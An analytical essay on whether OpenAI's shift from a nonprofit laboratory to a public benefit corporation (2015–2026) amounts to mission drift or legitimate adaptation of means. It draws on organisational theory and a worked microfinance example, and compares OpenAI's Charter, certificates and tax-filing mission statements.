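# How to tell mission drift from legitimate adaptation of means at OpenAI

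## What OpenAI changed between 2015 and 2026

OpenAI is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Researchers and technology investors founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no products or business model. In 2026 a nonprofit is still at the top, but the work happens in a company that has outside shareholders and is preparing to sell shares to the public. It was valued at $852 billion in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

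Critics call this history mission drift, a change in what an organisation does that moves it away from the goal its founders set. OpenAI's leaders call it an adaptation of means, a change of method, structure or funding that serves the same goal under new conditions. Deciding which description fits requires first knowing what OpenAI changed.

### A laboratory becomes a company, 2015–2022

In its launch statement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a financial return. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and other backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) later reported raising $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits and discounts. MIT Technology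 Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the founders' hope, in the launch statement, that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website no longer includes the word "safely".

A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody holds shares in it or takes a cut of its surplus. Its directors have a legal duty to use its money and property for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing that duty. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), the nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui explained that for OpenAI these are the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where nearly all its assets are.

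In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a one-page statement of the principles it will follow in pursuing its mission. The Charter gives the mission in the form OpenAI still uses, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also says that OpenAI owes humanity its "primary fiduciary duty", meaning its first obligation to act in another's interest. In the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI also said it expected to need "substantial resources" and to publish less of its research in future.

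OpenAI first changed its structure because it needed money. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI coined the term for a hybrid that no existing legal form provided. Investors and employees could hold stakes in the company, but each stake had a cap on its total payout (100 times the sum invested, for the first round), and everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

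OpenAI LP had about 100 employees, and OpenAI described its work in the announcement as focused "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. OpenAI later wrote that by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI arrived, so it built a first product. It released ChatGPT in 2022, and two years later more than 300 million people were using it every week.

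### The fight over control, 2023–2025

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid in his communications. The directors had the legal right to do this. Most of the staff then threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back. Most of the directors lost their seats, though Adam D'Angelo, who was already on the board in 2019, is still there today. Bethany McLean, a co-host of the Chicago Booth Review podcast, concluded that the board had turned out to be "toothless", which is a fair description of those few days. The episode did not change the board's formal powers, but the board had no way to use them against a workforce ready to leave.

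In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it converted to a more conventional for-profit business, according to Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University. On 27 December OpenAI published a plan to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. This corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its wealth on charitable work in health care, education and science. Fortune (2024) reported that the nonprofit would no longer have a controlling role.

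A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding documents name a public purpose. It can pay dividends to shareholders and list on a stock exchange, but its directors must weigh that purpose alongside the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects. The law requires directors only to "balance" these things, so PBC status does not by itself put the mission ahead of profit, as The News International noted in its report on the plan. Asked what such a purpose amounts to if it is only an aspiration, Chan Loui answered, "It's good PR." Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and the clothing company Patagonia are also PBCs.

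Musk, who had left the board in 2018, was by then suing to stop the conversion, and the attorneys general of both states were looking into it. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. OpenAI kept the other half of the December plan, under which the capped-profit company would become a PBC and ordinary stock would replace the caps on returns.

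OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025 and called it a recapitalisation. The attorneys general had agreed not to oppose it, subject to conditions. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company's shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These figures come from OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company has since sought tens of billions of dollars in new investment, which would shrink the percentage of every holder who did not buy more. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to an undisclosed number of further shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

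The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group, but it also holds special voting rights that no other shareholder has. It alone appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time. It would keep those rights with a much smaller stake, so the 26% figure doesn't support Ebrahim's claim that the nonprofit board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control over the company.

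Its control is nonetheless narrower than it was. The table summarizes the fullest comparison, which is in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the December plan.

| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | OpenAI Group PBC, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control, down to management | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors; approves safety and security decisions |
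| Weight of the mission against profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
| Who governs AGI once it exists | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of equity (a 2023 press report), plus all profit above the caps | Shares worth a reported $30 billion | 26% of shares, plus the warrant |

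The Foundation exercises its power over safety through its Safety and Security Committee, which can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model. Zico Kolter chairs the committee. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined it and the Foundation's board in September 2026, as he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026).

Two features of the arrangement weaken the Foundation's power over the company. At closing, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so nearly all the people who could dismiss the company's directors were those directors themselves. A second Foundation director was due to leave the company's board within a year. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. This looks unlikely on the October 2025 holdings, because if the Foundation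 voted its 26% against a removal, the others would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds. The overlap between the boards is the more serious weakness because it weakens the Foundation's power even without a hostile vote.

### The share offering

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In the short notice, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI said that it expected the filing to leak, that it had not decided on timing, and that some of what it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company.

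OpenAI will not go public in 2026. In an interview on 11 September, Altman called this "an ill-advised moment to go public", given "everything happening with safety", as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. The window is now 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. But a delay had been under discussion since June, when the reported motives were commercial. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, wrote that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, and Ma recalls that SpaceX had just gone public and its shares had jumped and then tumbled. Safety may well have become the main reason by September, but it was not the only one on record, so the delay cannot count as a pure act of restraint.

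### Two readings of the same record

Altman holds that OpenAI's goal has stayed the same and that its means have changed to fit reality. OpenAI had said the same in a December 2024 post, writing, "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal". In his letter to employees of May 2025, which OpenAI published with the announcement that the nonprofit would keep control, Altman recalled founders "staring at each other around a kitchen table" with no idea that AI would need hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. He argued that the profit caps made sense when one laboratory looked likely to dominate, but no longer do now that there are many laboratories. On this view, a widely used chatbot is itself one of the most direct ways of fulfilling the mission.

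Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, thinks its changes amount to mission drift. Hedley and three co-signatories of the Not For Private Gain statement argue that nonprofit governance of AGI was a core part of what OpenAI set out to achieve, and that the 2019 company existed only to pay for it. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have kept AGI off the market. The new terms removed that exclusion. In the four signatories' view, commercial goals have been "elevated from means to end". They still call the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan and welcome the company's renewed commitment to the Charter.

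Hedley and Altman agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether nonprofit control was ever part of the goal or only one way of reaching it.

### Four questions to put to the record

Four criteria can help to decide between the readings:

1. **Fixed ends.** Did the end stay the same while the means changed?
2. **Sacrifice.** Did OpenAI ever accept a real cost in revenue or speed that only its mission explains?
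3. **Disclosure and justification.** Did OpenAI announce each change openly, with reasons that stand up?
4. **Personal gain.** Did the people who decided on the changes profit from them?

The move from nonprofit to PBC does not settle whether OpenAI drifted, because a company's work and its legal form can change at different times. Between March 2019 and October 2025, OpenAI's basic legal form hardly changed, with a nonprofit board controlling a capped-profit company throughout. In those years it grew from 100 people with no commercial products to running one of the most widely used consumer services in the world. If OpenAI drifted, much of the drift could have happened then, and a check of its legal form would have missed it. Legal form can also change while the work stays the same, as OpenAI said was the case when it created the capped-profit company in 2019.

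Neither legal form determines how an organisation will behave. OpenAI was under full nonprofit control in November 2023, yet its board could not enforce its decision to dismiss the chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer has been a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit owner since 2016, and Ebrahim, a firm critic of OpenAI's restructuring, cites it as a company that can take investment without compromising its purpose. Legal form does determine who can reject a profitable decision and on what grounds, but only OpenAI's conduct can show whether anyone there has done so and what they gave up.

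## Define drift and adaptation so that either finding is possible

An assessor needs a definition of mission drift under which the evidence could show either drift or legitimate adaptation. Scholars define the term in several ways, and two of them would decide OpenAI's case before anyone looked at its conduct. One defines drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organisation's image and its actions, so OpenAI has drifted simply because its critics perceive one. Another defines drift as a change that nobody intended, which rules out OpenAI's restructurings because its leaders planned and announced them.

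### Drift as a perception

*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019), a general theory of mission drift from management research, defines drift as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image, meaning what they think is central and distinctive about it. JetBlue, for example, promised to bring humanity back to air travel and then gained a reputation for mistreating its passengers.

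On their account, audiences judge a change of course by its authenticity, which is how well the organisation's conduct fits its image, and its responsiveness, which is how well that conduct fits a changing environment. An organisation can do well on one and badly on the other. Blockbuster, the video-rental chain, stuck to its familiar business and did badly on responsiveness. It began to notice in 1999 that customers' habits were shifting, but did not rent DVDs online until 2004. Drift can therefore help an organisation survive when staying the same could ruin it.

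Audiences' reactions also depend on whether leaders planned the change and whether it affects the core of the business. When leaders design and oversee a change, which Grimes and colleagues call coordination, it looks intentional, and people are readier to accept it as an extension of what the organisation already was. Observers saw Google's planned moves into robotics and biotechnology as enterprising, even though its stated mission was to organise the world's information. General Motors, by contrast, let its brands expand into each other's markets until some Chevrolets cost more than Cadillacs, and the cars no longer seemed true to their brands. The core of a business is its main customers, what it offers them and how it attracts resources. Changes to the core, such as Netflix's decision to make its own programmes, make an organisation look more responsive than changes to the periphery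 do.

OpenAI's changes were mostly coordinated and core. Its leaders designed the capped-profit company and the recapitalisation, and the move from research to consumer products changed whom it served and how it raised money. The theory therefore predicts fairly lenient judgements, but the December 2024 plan, which OpenAI explained at length, drew scrutiny from two attorneys general and an organised opposition campaign. Planning and explanation clearly did not secure acceptance. This does not refute the prediction, because an unexplained conversion might have been received even worse.

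Grimes and colleagues also describe how organisations respond when critics accuse them of drifting. Leaders first try to manage impressions by playing down the change (containing), arguing that it fits the existing mission (justifying), or restating the organisation's identity broadly enough to cover it (abstracting), as Apple Computer did when it dropped "Computer" from its name. If that fails, they change how they govern the organisation. Some tighten control over everything it does, and others separate the activity that looks out of place, as Disney did when it released films for mature audiences under the name Touchstone.

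OpenAI closely followed this sequence: it first justified the December 2024 plan and then, with critics unpersuaded, let the nonprofit keep control. An unfairly accused organisation would have every reason to do the same, so the fit is not evidence of drift. The concession on control doesn't prove good faith either, since it could also be a way to repair OpenAI's image.

The theory explains how a reputation for drifting arises and fades, but gives no way to tell whether an organisation deserves it. Its proponents concede that outcomes which please an organisation's audiences may not benefit society. Writing for investors in Barron's, Grimes (2019) called it a "lazy and often false assumption" that new directions damage a company. That may be right about investors, but OpenAI says it exists for humanity, and most of humanity has no say in OpenAI's reputation. A company could also abandon its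 mission skilfully enough that nobody objected. Perceived drift is therefore a good reason to investigate OpenAI, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI has drifted.

### Several missions and deliberate change

In reply, *Anchors Aweigh?* (Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, 2020) objected that the theory assumes every organisation has one clear mission that its important audiences understand and accept. Most organisations have several goals. Some keep them in separate units (segregated missions), and some try to combine them into a coherent whole (integrated missions). Drift is fairly easy to spot when there is a single mission. When missions are segregated, one group may see a change as faithful while another sees it as a betrayal. When they are integrated, there is "no clear referent" for assessing drift. For example, a nanotechnology start-up that spends more on research might be drifting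 away from selling products or investing in what it will sell later.

OpenAI has one stated mission, but its leaders have proposed different ways of relating it to the business. The December 2024 plan was segregated, because it left the AI business to the company and charitable work to the nonprofit. The October 2025 arrangement is closer to integrated, because one company pursues both profit and the mission.

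Altman views a widely used chatbot as itself a way of fulfilling the mission. This is an example of what Varendh-Mansson and colleagues call a "theory of integration", an account of how an organisation's goals fit together. People who accept Altman's view will see ChatGPT's growth as progress on the mission and sceptics will see it as drift, so more growth figures will not resolve the disagreement. Cases where the goals conflict are more useful, because what OpenAI gives up shows which goal it ranks higher.

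Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also complain that the theory blurs drift with ordinary strategic change. Earlier scholars used "drift" for a slow, unintentional process that people often recognise only in retrospect. *From mission drift to practice drift* (2025), an article in *Organization Studies*, keeps that sense and defines drift in an organisation's practices as "unintended, unnoticed and unwanted" by the people in it.

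This older sense fits part of OpenAI's history. OpenAI could have grown from a laboratory without products into a mass-market business through many small decisions that nobody regarded as changes of mission. As a complete definition, though, it has the absurd result that a board could avoid the charge of drift by deliberately voting to abandon its mission.

The two camps also disagree about how audiences treat deliberate change. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues expect most organisations to suffer more for openly and intentionally departing from their mission than for doing so by accident, though they think audiences may be more forgiving when missions are integrated. They cite Muhammad Yunus, who founded the Grameen Bank to lend to poor people in Bangladesh and attacked microfinance organisations that chose to become for-profit companies. The criticism receded, they write, when defenders argued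 that only public capital could take small loans to enough of the people who needed them. OpenAI makes nearly the same argument about the cost of computing power, but the fact that it quietened critics of microfinance doesn't show that it is true.

In their rejoinder, *Beyond hybridity*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao reply that their original article already dealt with organisations that have more than one mission. They are partly right, because the article describes in detail how competing values inside and around an organisation can make it drift. But it measures that drift against a single image, which forms as outsiders come to agree on what to expect. Hedley and Altman have different images of OpenAI, and the theory offers no way to choose between them.

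### Goal displacement, reorientation and amoral drift

Drift overlaps with goal displacement, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1957. In goal displacement, people's commitment moves from an organisation's aims to its rules and procedures. A safety team that completed every form but no longer asked whether the model was safe would be an example. This can happen while an organisation's structure, funding and products stay the same, so an assessor who looked only at OpenAI's restructurings would miss it.

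Minkoff and Powell (2006) use the term "reorientation" for when a nonprofit broadens its mission to survive in changed surroundings without sacrificing its original intent. OpenAI describes its own history similarly, except that it says it changed only its approach. In either case, the hard part is showing that the original intent survived.

An organisation can also revise its purpose for good reasons. Kodeih, Schildt and colleagues (2026), in *Social Purpose Formation and Evolution in Nonprofit Organizations*, followed a new nonprofit for five years, from the first discussions about founding it until its work settled around a new statement of purpose. Its leaders had an abstract vision, but the volunteers, who dealt directly with the people it helped, pressed for something more concrete and achievable. The study concludes that leaders protect a purpose against drift, while members keep it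 relevant.

That is a reason not to treat every change of purpose as a betrayal, but it helps OpenAI only to a limited extent. The nonprofit's purpose changed because of what volunteers learned from its beneficiaries, whereas OpenAI changed its structure to raise money. Kodeih and colleagues' distinction between purpose ("why do we exist?") and identity ("who are we?") helps OpenAI more. Taking on shareholders changed what kind of organisation OpenAI is, but a critic has to show separately that it also changed OpenAI's purpose.

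Amoral drift is the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of why companies on the stock market tend to shed their social commitments. Suppose a company gives up some profit to avoid polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers its shareholders a high price. Each shareholder has so few votes that one decision to sell hardly affects the outcome, and even those who would prefer a clean company sell. Directors who want to keep control expect this and adopt the polluting strategy themselves. Directors who believe the law requires them to maximise the share price will adopt it even without a bidder.

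*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies were private and had shielded their boards from shareholders. The chapter attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders" rather than shareholders, meaning employees and suppliers whom a company cannot do without and who also have a large stake in its future profits. At OpenAI these were the staff and Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. Altman's dismissal in November 2023 put investors off buying employees' shares. After he returned, a sale of employees' shares completed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. On this account, the board gave way to pressure from its staff and Microsoft. The chapter presents this as speculation, and the staff may have wanted Altman back for reasons other than money.

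The chapter appeared before the recapitalisation. OpenAI now has one of the defences Hart and Zingales suggest, a foundation that controls the board. But the Foundation's voting rights do not let it stop staff from leaving or a supplier from withdrawing.

Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, identifies heavy dependence on one provider of resources as a cause of drift. Grimes and colleagues expect the core business to change both in organisations that depend on outsiders for money and in those with so much spare money that they spend it without discipline. These theories give good reason to expect OpenAI to come under pressure to drift, but they can't show that it has drifted.

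### A worked example from microfinance

Microfinance institutions make very small loans to people ordinary banks do not serve. Many describe their mission as reducing poverty. Researchers commonly judge them by average loan size, reasoning that poorer people borrow less. Critics take a rising average as a sign that a lender has left the poor for better-off clients.

*On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) gives two explanations for a rising average loan size that don't involve mission drift. One is progressive lending, in which lenders often raise the credit limit of clients who have repaid earlier loans. The other is cross-subsidy, in which a lender may take on better-off clients because the profit on their larger loans pays for lending to more poor people. The paper uses the term "mission drift" only when neither explanation applies and the lender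 takes on better-off clients because it is profitable, crowding out poor clients.

An invented example shows why average loan size is not enough to tell these cases apart. A lender starts with 1,000 poor clients, who borrow $100 each. Some years later, its average loan is $200. The table gives three ways this could have happened.

| Explanation | Original or similar poor clients | Better-off clients | Average loan | Change in poor clients served |
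|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive lending | 1,000 borrowing $200 | None | $200 | None |
| Cross-subsidy | 1,200 borrowing $100 | 400 borrowing $500 | $200 | 200 more |
| Mission drift | 600 borrowing $100 | 200 borrowing $500 | $200 | 400 fewer |

Only the number of poor clients distinguishes cross-subsidy from drift here. The client mix is the same in both cases, with a quarter of the clients wealthier than the rest.

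Drift is just as hard to identify in real lenders. In 2007 the average loan was $188 at BRAC, a Bangladeshi organisation whose mission was poverty reduction, and $199 at Spandana, an Indian lender that aimed to be a leading financial company. Armendáriz and Szafarz ask whether an $11 difference is enough to call Spandana a case of drift. They also compare the world's ten largest microfinance lenders. The four whose main mission was poverty reduction had an average loan of about $175, against $1,065 for the other six. The gap was much smaller as a share of national income per person, at 25% for the four and 35% for the six, using figures for 2006.

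Whether an organization has drifted depends as much on its stated mission as on the measure used. Compartamos, a Mexican bank with an average loan of $450, said its mission was to create development opportunities, and it did not advertise itself as an anti-poverty lender. Critics often cite it as a lender that drifted, but its large loans were not obviously a departure from what it had promised.

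Average loan size did not grow across the microfinance industry. *Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) used data that rating agencies had collected on 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008. The average loan was just under $750 after adjustment for local prices, and according to MicroCapital's summary of the study, it fell by 2.2% from 1999 to 2007. Income per person in developing countries rose by 97.1% between 1998 and 2008, so loans shrank considerably relative to incomes. Group lending and rural lending, which tend to reach poorer people, both increased. However, lenders' preference for female clients weakened, which is some evidence of drift.

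An industry average can hide individual lenders that drifted, and lenders that specialised in small loans may have entered the data late. Mersland and Strøm therefore also examined what made loans larger. Loan size rose with a lender's profit and cost per client, and cost mattered more. So a lender can move away from the poor because small loans are expensive to administer, not because it has become greedier, and the poor clients it turns away are no better off in that case.

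Mersland and Strøm do not separate the explanations for larger loans. They count a larger loan to a successful existing client as drift, but Armendáriz and Szafarz would call that loan progressive lending. Mersland and Strøm also do not test for cross-subsidy. Armendáriz and Szafarz conclude that no existing study could distinguish cross-subsidy from drift.

Some of the research that Mersland and Strøm review came closer. Hishigsuren studied one lender in Bangladesh using its records, surveys and interviews, and found no statistically significant drift in how well it reached poor clients. Christen's *Commercialization and Mission Drift* (2001) directly examined whether larger loans in Latin America came from a maturing clientele or from drift, and concluded that drift was not the cause. These findings suggest that commercial lenders can stay faithful to a social mission, but they do not show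 that any particular lender did or that an AI company would.

Revenue growth doesn't by itself show whether OpenAI has drifted, just as a rising average loan doesn't show whether a lender to the poor has. Revenue would rise if OpenAI had traded its mission for profit, but also if ChatGPT sales were cross-subsidizing work on safe and widely shared AGI. The company's valuation is ambiguous for the same reason. A better question is whether work that serves the mission grew along with revenue or was sacrificed for it. This is harder to answer for OpenAI than for a lender, which can count its poor clients every year, because OpenAI has no comparable measure of progress on its mission.

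### A working definition

The most useful definition for judging OpenAI follows Armendáriz and Szafarz in focusing on the organization's purpose. A change is mission drift if it moves OpenAI away from the purpose it was set up to serve, and adaptation of means if it serves the same purpose under new conditions.

Neither definition depends on intentions or public opinion, so a change can be drift even if it is deliberate, popular and lawful, or adaptation even if it outrages critics. Motives still matter as evidence, because people who stand to gain from a change may overlook its harm to the mission.

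"Away from" implies a comparison, and the fair comparison is with the other courses open to OpenAI when it made each change. Comparing OpenAI only with what it was in 2015 would assume that it could have continued unchanged. Donations had fallen far short of what its backers pledged, and a laboratory that could not afford leading research might have had little influence on how AGI turned out. A critic should therefore be able to name a feasible alternative that would have served the end better. OpenAI has to show that the terms on which it took the money served the end at least as well as the alternatives would have, not just that it needed the money.

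An assessor should judge each change separately. *From mission drift to practice drift* allows for partial drift and for drift that is neutral towards the mission, and OpenAI's record could contain both. The company might have adapted when it capped investors' profits in 2019 and drifted when it removed the caps in 2025. If the evidence favours neither description, the assessor should find that neither side has made its case.

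OpenAI would pass if it used its new resources to expand work that only the mission explains, and if it gave up meaningful revenue or speed when either conflicted with the mission. It would fail if, as the business grew, that work shrank or OpenAI kept choosing revenue or speed over it. The result still depends on what counts as part of the end rather than a means to it. If Hedley is right that nonprofit control is part of the end, then weakening it was drift no matter what OpenAI did with the money.

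## Choose the mission text and sort ends from means

Before judging whether OpenAI moved away from its purpose, an assessor has to choose a baseline text, the statement of the mission against which to judge later conduct. The assessor then has to decide which of OpenAI's promises were part of the end and which were only means of reaching it. Both choices should come before looking at the conduct, because OpenAI has described its mission in so many ways since 2015 that a critic and a defender can each find a wording that suits them.

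### The candidate texts

The oldest text is the certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created the nonprofit on 8 December 2015. OpenAI rewrote the certificate's purpose clause in April 2020, so there are two versions to choose from. OpenAI published its launch statement on 11 December 2015 and its Charter in 2018. It also describes its mission in its annual tax filing, and in April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles on the company's website.

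| Text | The end, in brief | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, 2015 | Fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that benefits the public | Legal force | OpenAI replaced it in 2020 |
| Launch statement, 2015 | Advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing a financial return | Donors and early staff joined on these terms | Loosely worded |
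| Charter, 2018 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Detailed promises that OpenAI invited the public to rely on | OpenAI calls the promises strategy |
| Certificate, 2020 | The same as the Charter | Legal force | Little detail |
| Tax filings, 2016–2024 | Six different wordings | A regulator reads them | They summarise a mission that other texts define |
| Principles, 2026 | The same as the Charter | Current | Later than most of the disputed changes |

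The certificate has the most legal force. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator, includes the 2015 version. That version commits the nonprofit to fund AI research, to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and not to operate for anyone's private gain. It also irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to those purposes. The 2015 purpose clause does not mention AGI or safety. Chan Loui quotes the later version in an article on the restructuring. It adopts the Charter's sentence about AGI and replaces the commitment to open-source technology with one to "distribute" it.

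That purpose now applies to the business too. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the restructuring agreements that contain the attorneys general's conditions for the recapitalisation, requires the company's mission to be identical to the one in the nonprofit's certificate. It also requires the Foundation to give 21 days' notice before agreeing to any change in the company's mission. Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its purpose, because the jury found that he had sued too late, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

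Few people rely on a certificate filed in Delaware, however. Donors and researchers who joined in 2015 would have read the launch statement, in which OpenAI hoped that its goal and structure would be "what matters most to the best in the field". Anyone using the statement should quote a copy from the time, such as the one in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), because OpenAI has altered its web page.

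OpenAI also encouraged people to rely on the Charter. Clark (2018) testified to the US Congress on OpenAI's behalf that the Charter "governs how we as an organization approach our mission". Altman said that year that OpenAI had published it so that the public would hold the organisation to account. Investors also knew about it, because their contract, the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (OpenAI, 2023), put the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles before any obligation to make a profit.

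The 2026 principles are the worst baseline. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and its section on universal prosperity includes an explanation of why OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". Because Altman wrote the principles partly to explain what OpenAI already does, they cannot show whether it had departed from an earlier purpose. They are better evidence of what OpenAI now thinks the mission requires. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared them with the Charter and concluded that OpenAI has become less concerned with AGI.

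The most defensible baseline takes the end itself from the 2020 certificate and the detail of what OpenAI said that end involved from the Charter. Both state the mission in the same words. But this baseline starts in 2018, so it omits anything OpenAI gave up when it replaced the 2015 wording. An assessor should therefore treat the rewording as a separate change and judge it against the 2015 texts. Otherwise an organisation could escape any charge of drift by rewriting its mission before changing its conduct.

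### The word "safely" in the 2024 tax filing

Choosing a different mission text can reverse the verdict on whether OpenAI has drifted, as a change in one of the nonprofit's tax filings shows. US charities must briefly describe their mission or main activities in a yearly return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, compares all nine of OpenAI's returns from 2016 to 2024 and explains that the IRS can use the description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption.

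In its tax returns for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In a second sentence, it promised safe technology and widely shared benefits. In its 2024 return, which became public in November 2025, OpenAI cut both sentences to one, stating that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

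Ebrahim took the cut, together with the restructuring, as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. OpenAI had added the word "safely" only in 2022, although all the earlier filings mentioned "safe AI technology". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, incorrectly reported that "safely" had been in every filing before the cut.

OpenAI removed safety from its mission relative to the 2022 filing. However, the new sentence had already been in the Charter and the 2020 certificate for years, so the mission did not change relative to those documents. The purpose clause of the 2015 certificate did not mention safety.

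The Charter is the fairest comparison because a tax return only summarises a mission that OpenAI defines elsewhere. Judged against the Charter, the edit is weak evidence of drift. Ebrahim makes a stronger argument that it is harder to hold directors responsible for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. But the directors are also bound by the California agreement, which makes the mission their only consideration on safety and security.

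The same edit removed the verb "build". From 2021 to 2023 OpenAI told the IRS that its mission was to build AI. In 2024 it went back to ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, which is what its critics insist the mission is. An assessor who counts the loss of "safely" against OpenAI should therefore count the loss of "build" in its favour. The edit also removed the freedom from needing a financial return, which is a more substantial loss than "safely" because the Charter and the restructuring agreements still cover safety, while OpenAI now promises freedom from financial pressure only for safety and security decisions.

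### A test for telling ends from means

Once the assessor has a text, they can sort OpenAI's promises into ends and means by asking one question about each item. If OpenAI dropped it but still fully achieved the end, would anything the baseline text promised be missing?

If a father promises his daughter a home-cooked birthday dinner and then orders from a restaurant, she eats just as well, but he hasn't fully kept his promise. Cooking was a constitutive means, a method that is itself part of the end, so dropping it changes the end. The type of stove is an ordinary means, because he could keep the promise using gas or electricity. If he had promised only "dinner", the restaurant meal would have been enough. Similarly, something can be part of OpenAI's end under one text of its mission and only a means under another.

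The test assumes that everything turned out well, so it can overlook the value of means that matter because nobody knows the outcome in advance. A driver who arrives safely without a seat belt has lost nothing, but was still wrong to take it off. Finding that something is a means therefore does not show that OpenAI could drop it without harm.

The table gives the results for the five items that critics and defenders of OpenAI dispute most. The reasons follow.

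| Item | 2015 certificate | 2015 launch statement | Charter and 2020 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AGI, or advancing AI | Part of the end | Part of the end | Means |
| Nonprofit control | Means | Means | Means, if the nonprofit keeps some influence over AGI |
| Nonprofit governance of AGI | Means | Means | Means |
| Freedom from the need for financial return | Means | Unclear | Means |
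| Open publication | Part of the end, "when applicable" | Means | Means |

### Building AGI, or ensuring that it benefits everyone

OpenAI has described its mission in both of these ways. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from OpenAI's lawyers to California's attorney general, first gives the mission as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity" and later as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". The difference affects almost every later judgement. Money and computing power nearly always help to build AGI, so if building it is the end, almost any successful fundraising serves the mission. If the end is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, OpenAI has to show that the money made a good outcome more likely.

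One can reasonably count building AGI as part of the end. In the Charter, OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effect on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Both 2015 texts go further and make AI research part of the purpose itself. A critic who holds OpenAI to its founding documents has to accept this along with the parts about openness.

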